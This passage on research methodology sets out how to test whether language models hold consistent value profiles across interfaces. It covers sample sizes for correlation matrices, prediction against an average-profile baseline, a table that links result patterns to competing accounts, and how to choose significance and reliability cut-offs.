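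The matrix also needs many models, because each correlation is calculated across models. With 25 models, a correlation must reach about .40 to be significant. Contreras used 25 and found a correlation of .10 between self-reported and human-rated boldness, with a 95% interval from −.33 to .47. That interval is too wide to show whether the two are unrelated or moderately related.

Researchers can learn more about each model by predicting its individual answers, because thousands of situations provide far more data than ten ranks. They would estimate a model's profile from its ratings in half of the situations, then use it to predict which value wins in its choices and free answers in the other half. The key comparison is with predictions from the average profile of the other models. If the average predicts 76% of a model's choices and the model's own profile predicts 77%, its own profile adds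 almost nothing. Existing results suggest that such predictions will be hard. *GYROval* reports that Kovač and colleagues found correlations below .3 between the values that models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task.

### Reading the results

The table links patterns of results to the accounts. The last two rows describe results that support none of them.

| Pattern of results | What it supports |
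|---|---|
| Distinctive profiles agree in every pair of interfaces as far as reliability permits; models match themselves better than others; the identity share is as high as in simulations with one profile | One profile plus noise |
| A model's profile differs between kinds of situation, and its own pattern recurs in new situations of each kind | If-then dispositions |
| Answers are reliable within each interface, but most models shift in the same direction between interfaces, as a prediction made in advance said they would | Preferences constructed by the task |
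| Ratings are reliable and distinctive, but predict choices and free answers no better than the average profile does | Trained self-description |
| Answers change with wording or option order, do not respond to higher stakes, and become neutral when the format allows it | No preference on many items |
| Raw profiles agree across interfaces, but reliable distinctive profiles do not | An order of values that most models share |
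| Distinctive profiles agree under one scorer only, or the intervals are too wide to exclude either answer | No conclusion about the models |

A model can fit more than one row. It might have a trained self-description and also no preference on many of the items.

Several cut-offs in such a test are conventions. Nothing about language models makes 5% the right significance level. Hung describes a reliability of .80 as the usual requirement for decisions about an individual case and .70 as the usual one for research, and both figures come from testing people. Chetvergov and colleagues set a reasonable minimum of 80% usable answers, but 75% would also have been reasonable. Researchers have not agreed on what share of matrix tests a set of measurements must pass, so the 68% for assigned personas cannot be classed as a pass or a failure.

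Other cut-offs follow from the design. The number of models determines how often a guess would pick the right model, the measured reliabilities limit how high a correlation to expect, and simulations with one planted profile show how large the identity share would be if the hypothesis were true. Researchers should base their main decision on these cut-offs and publish them before collecting the answers.
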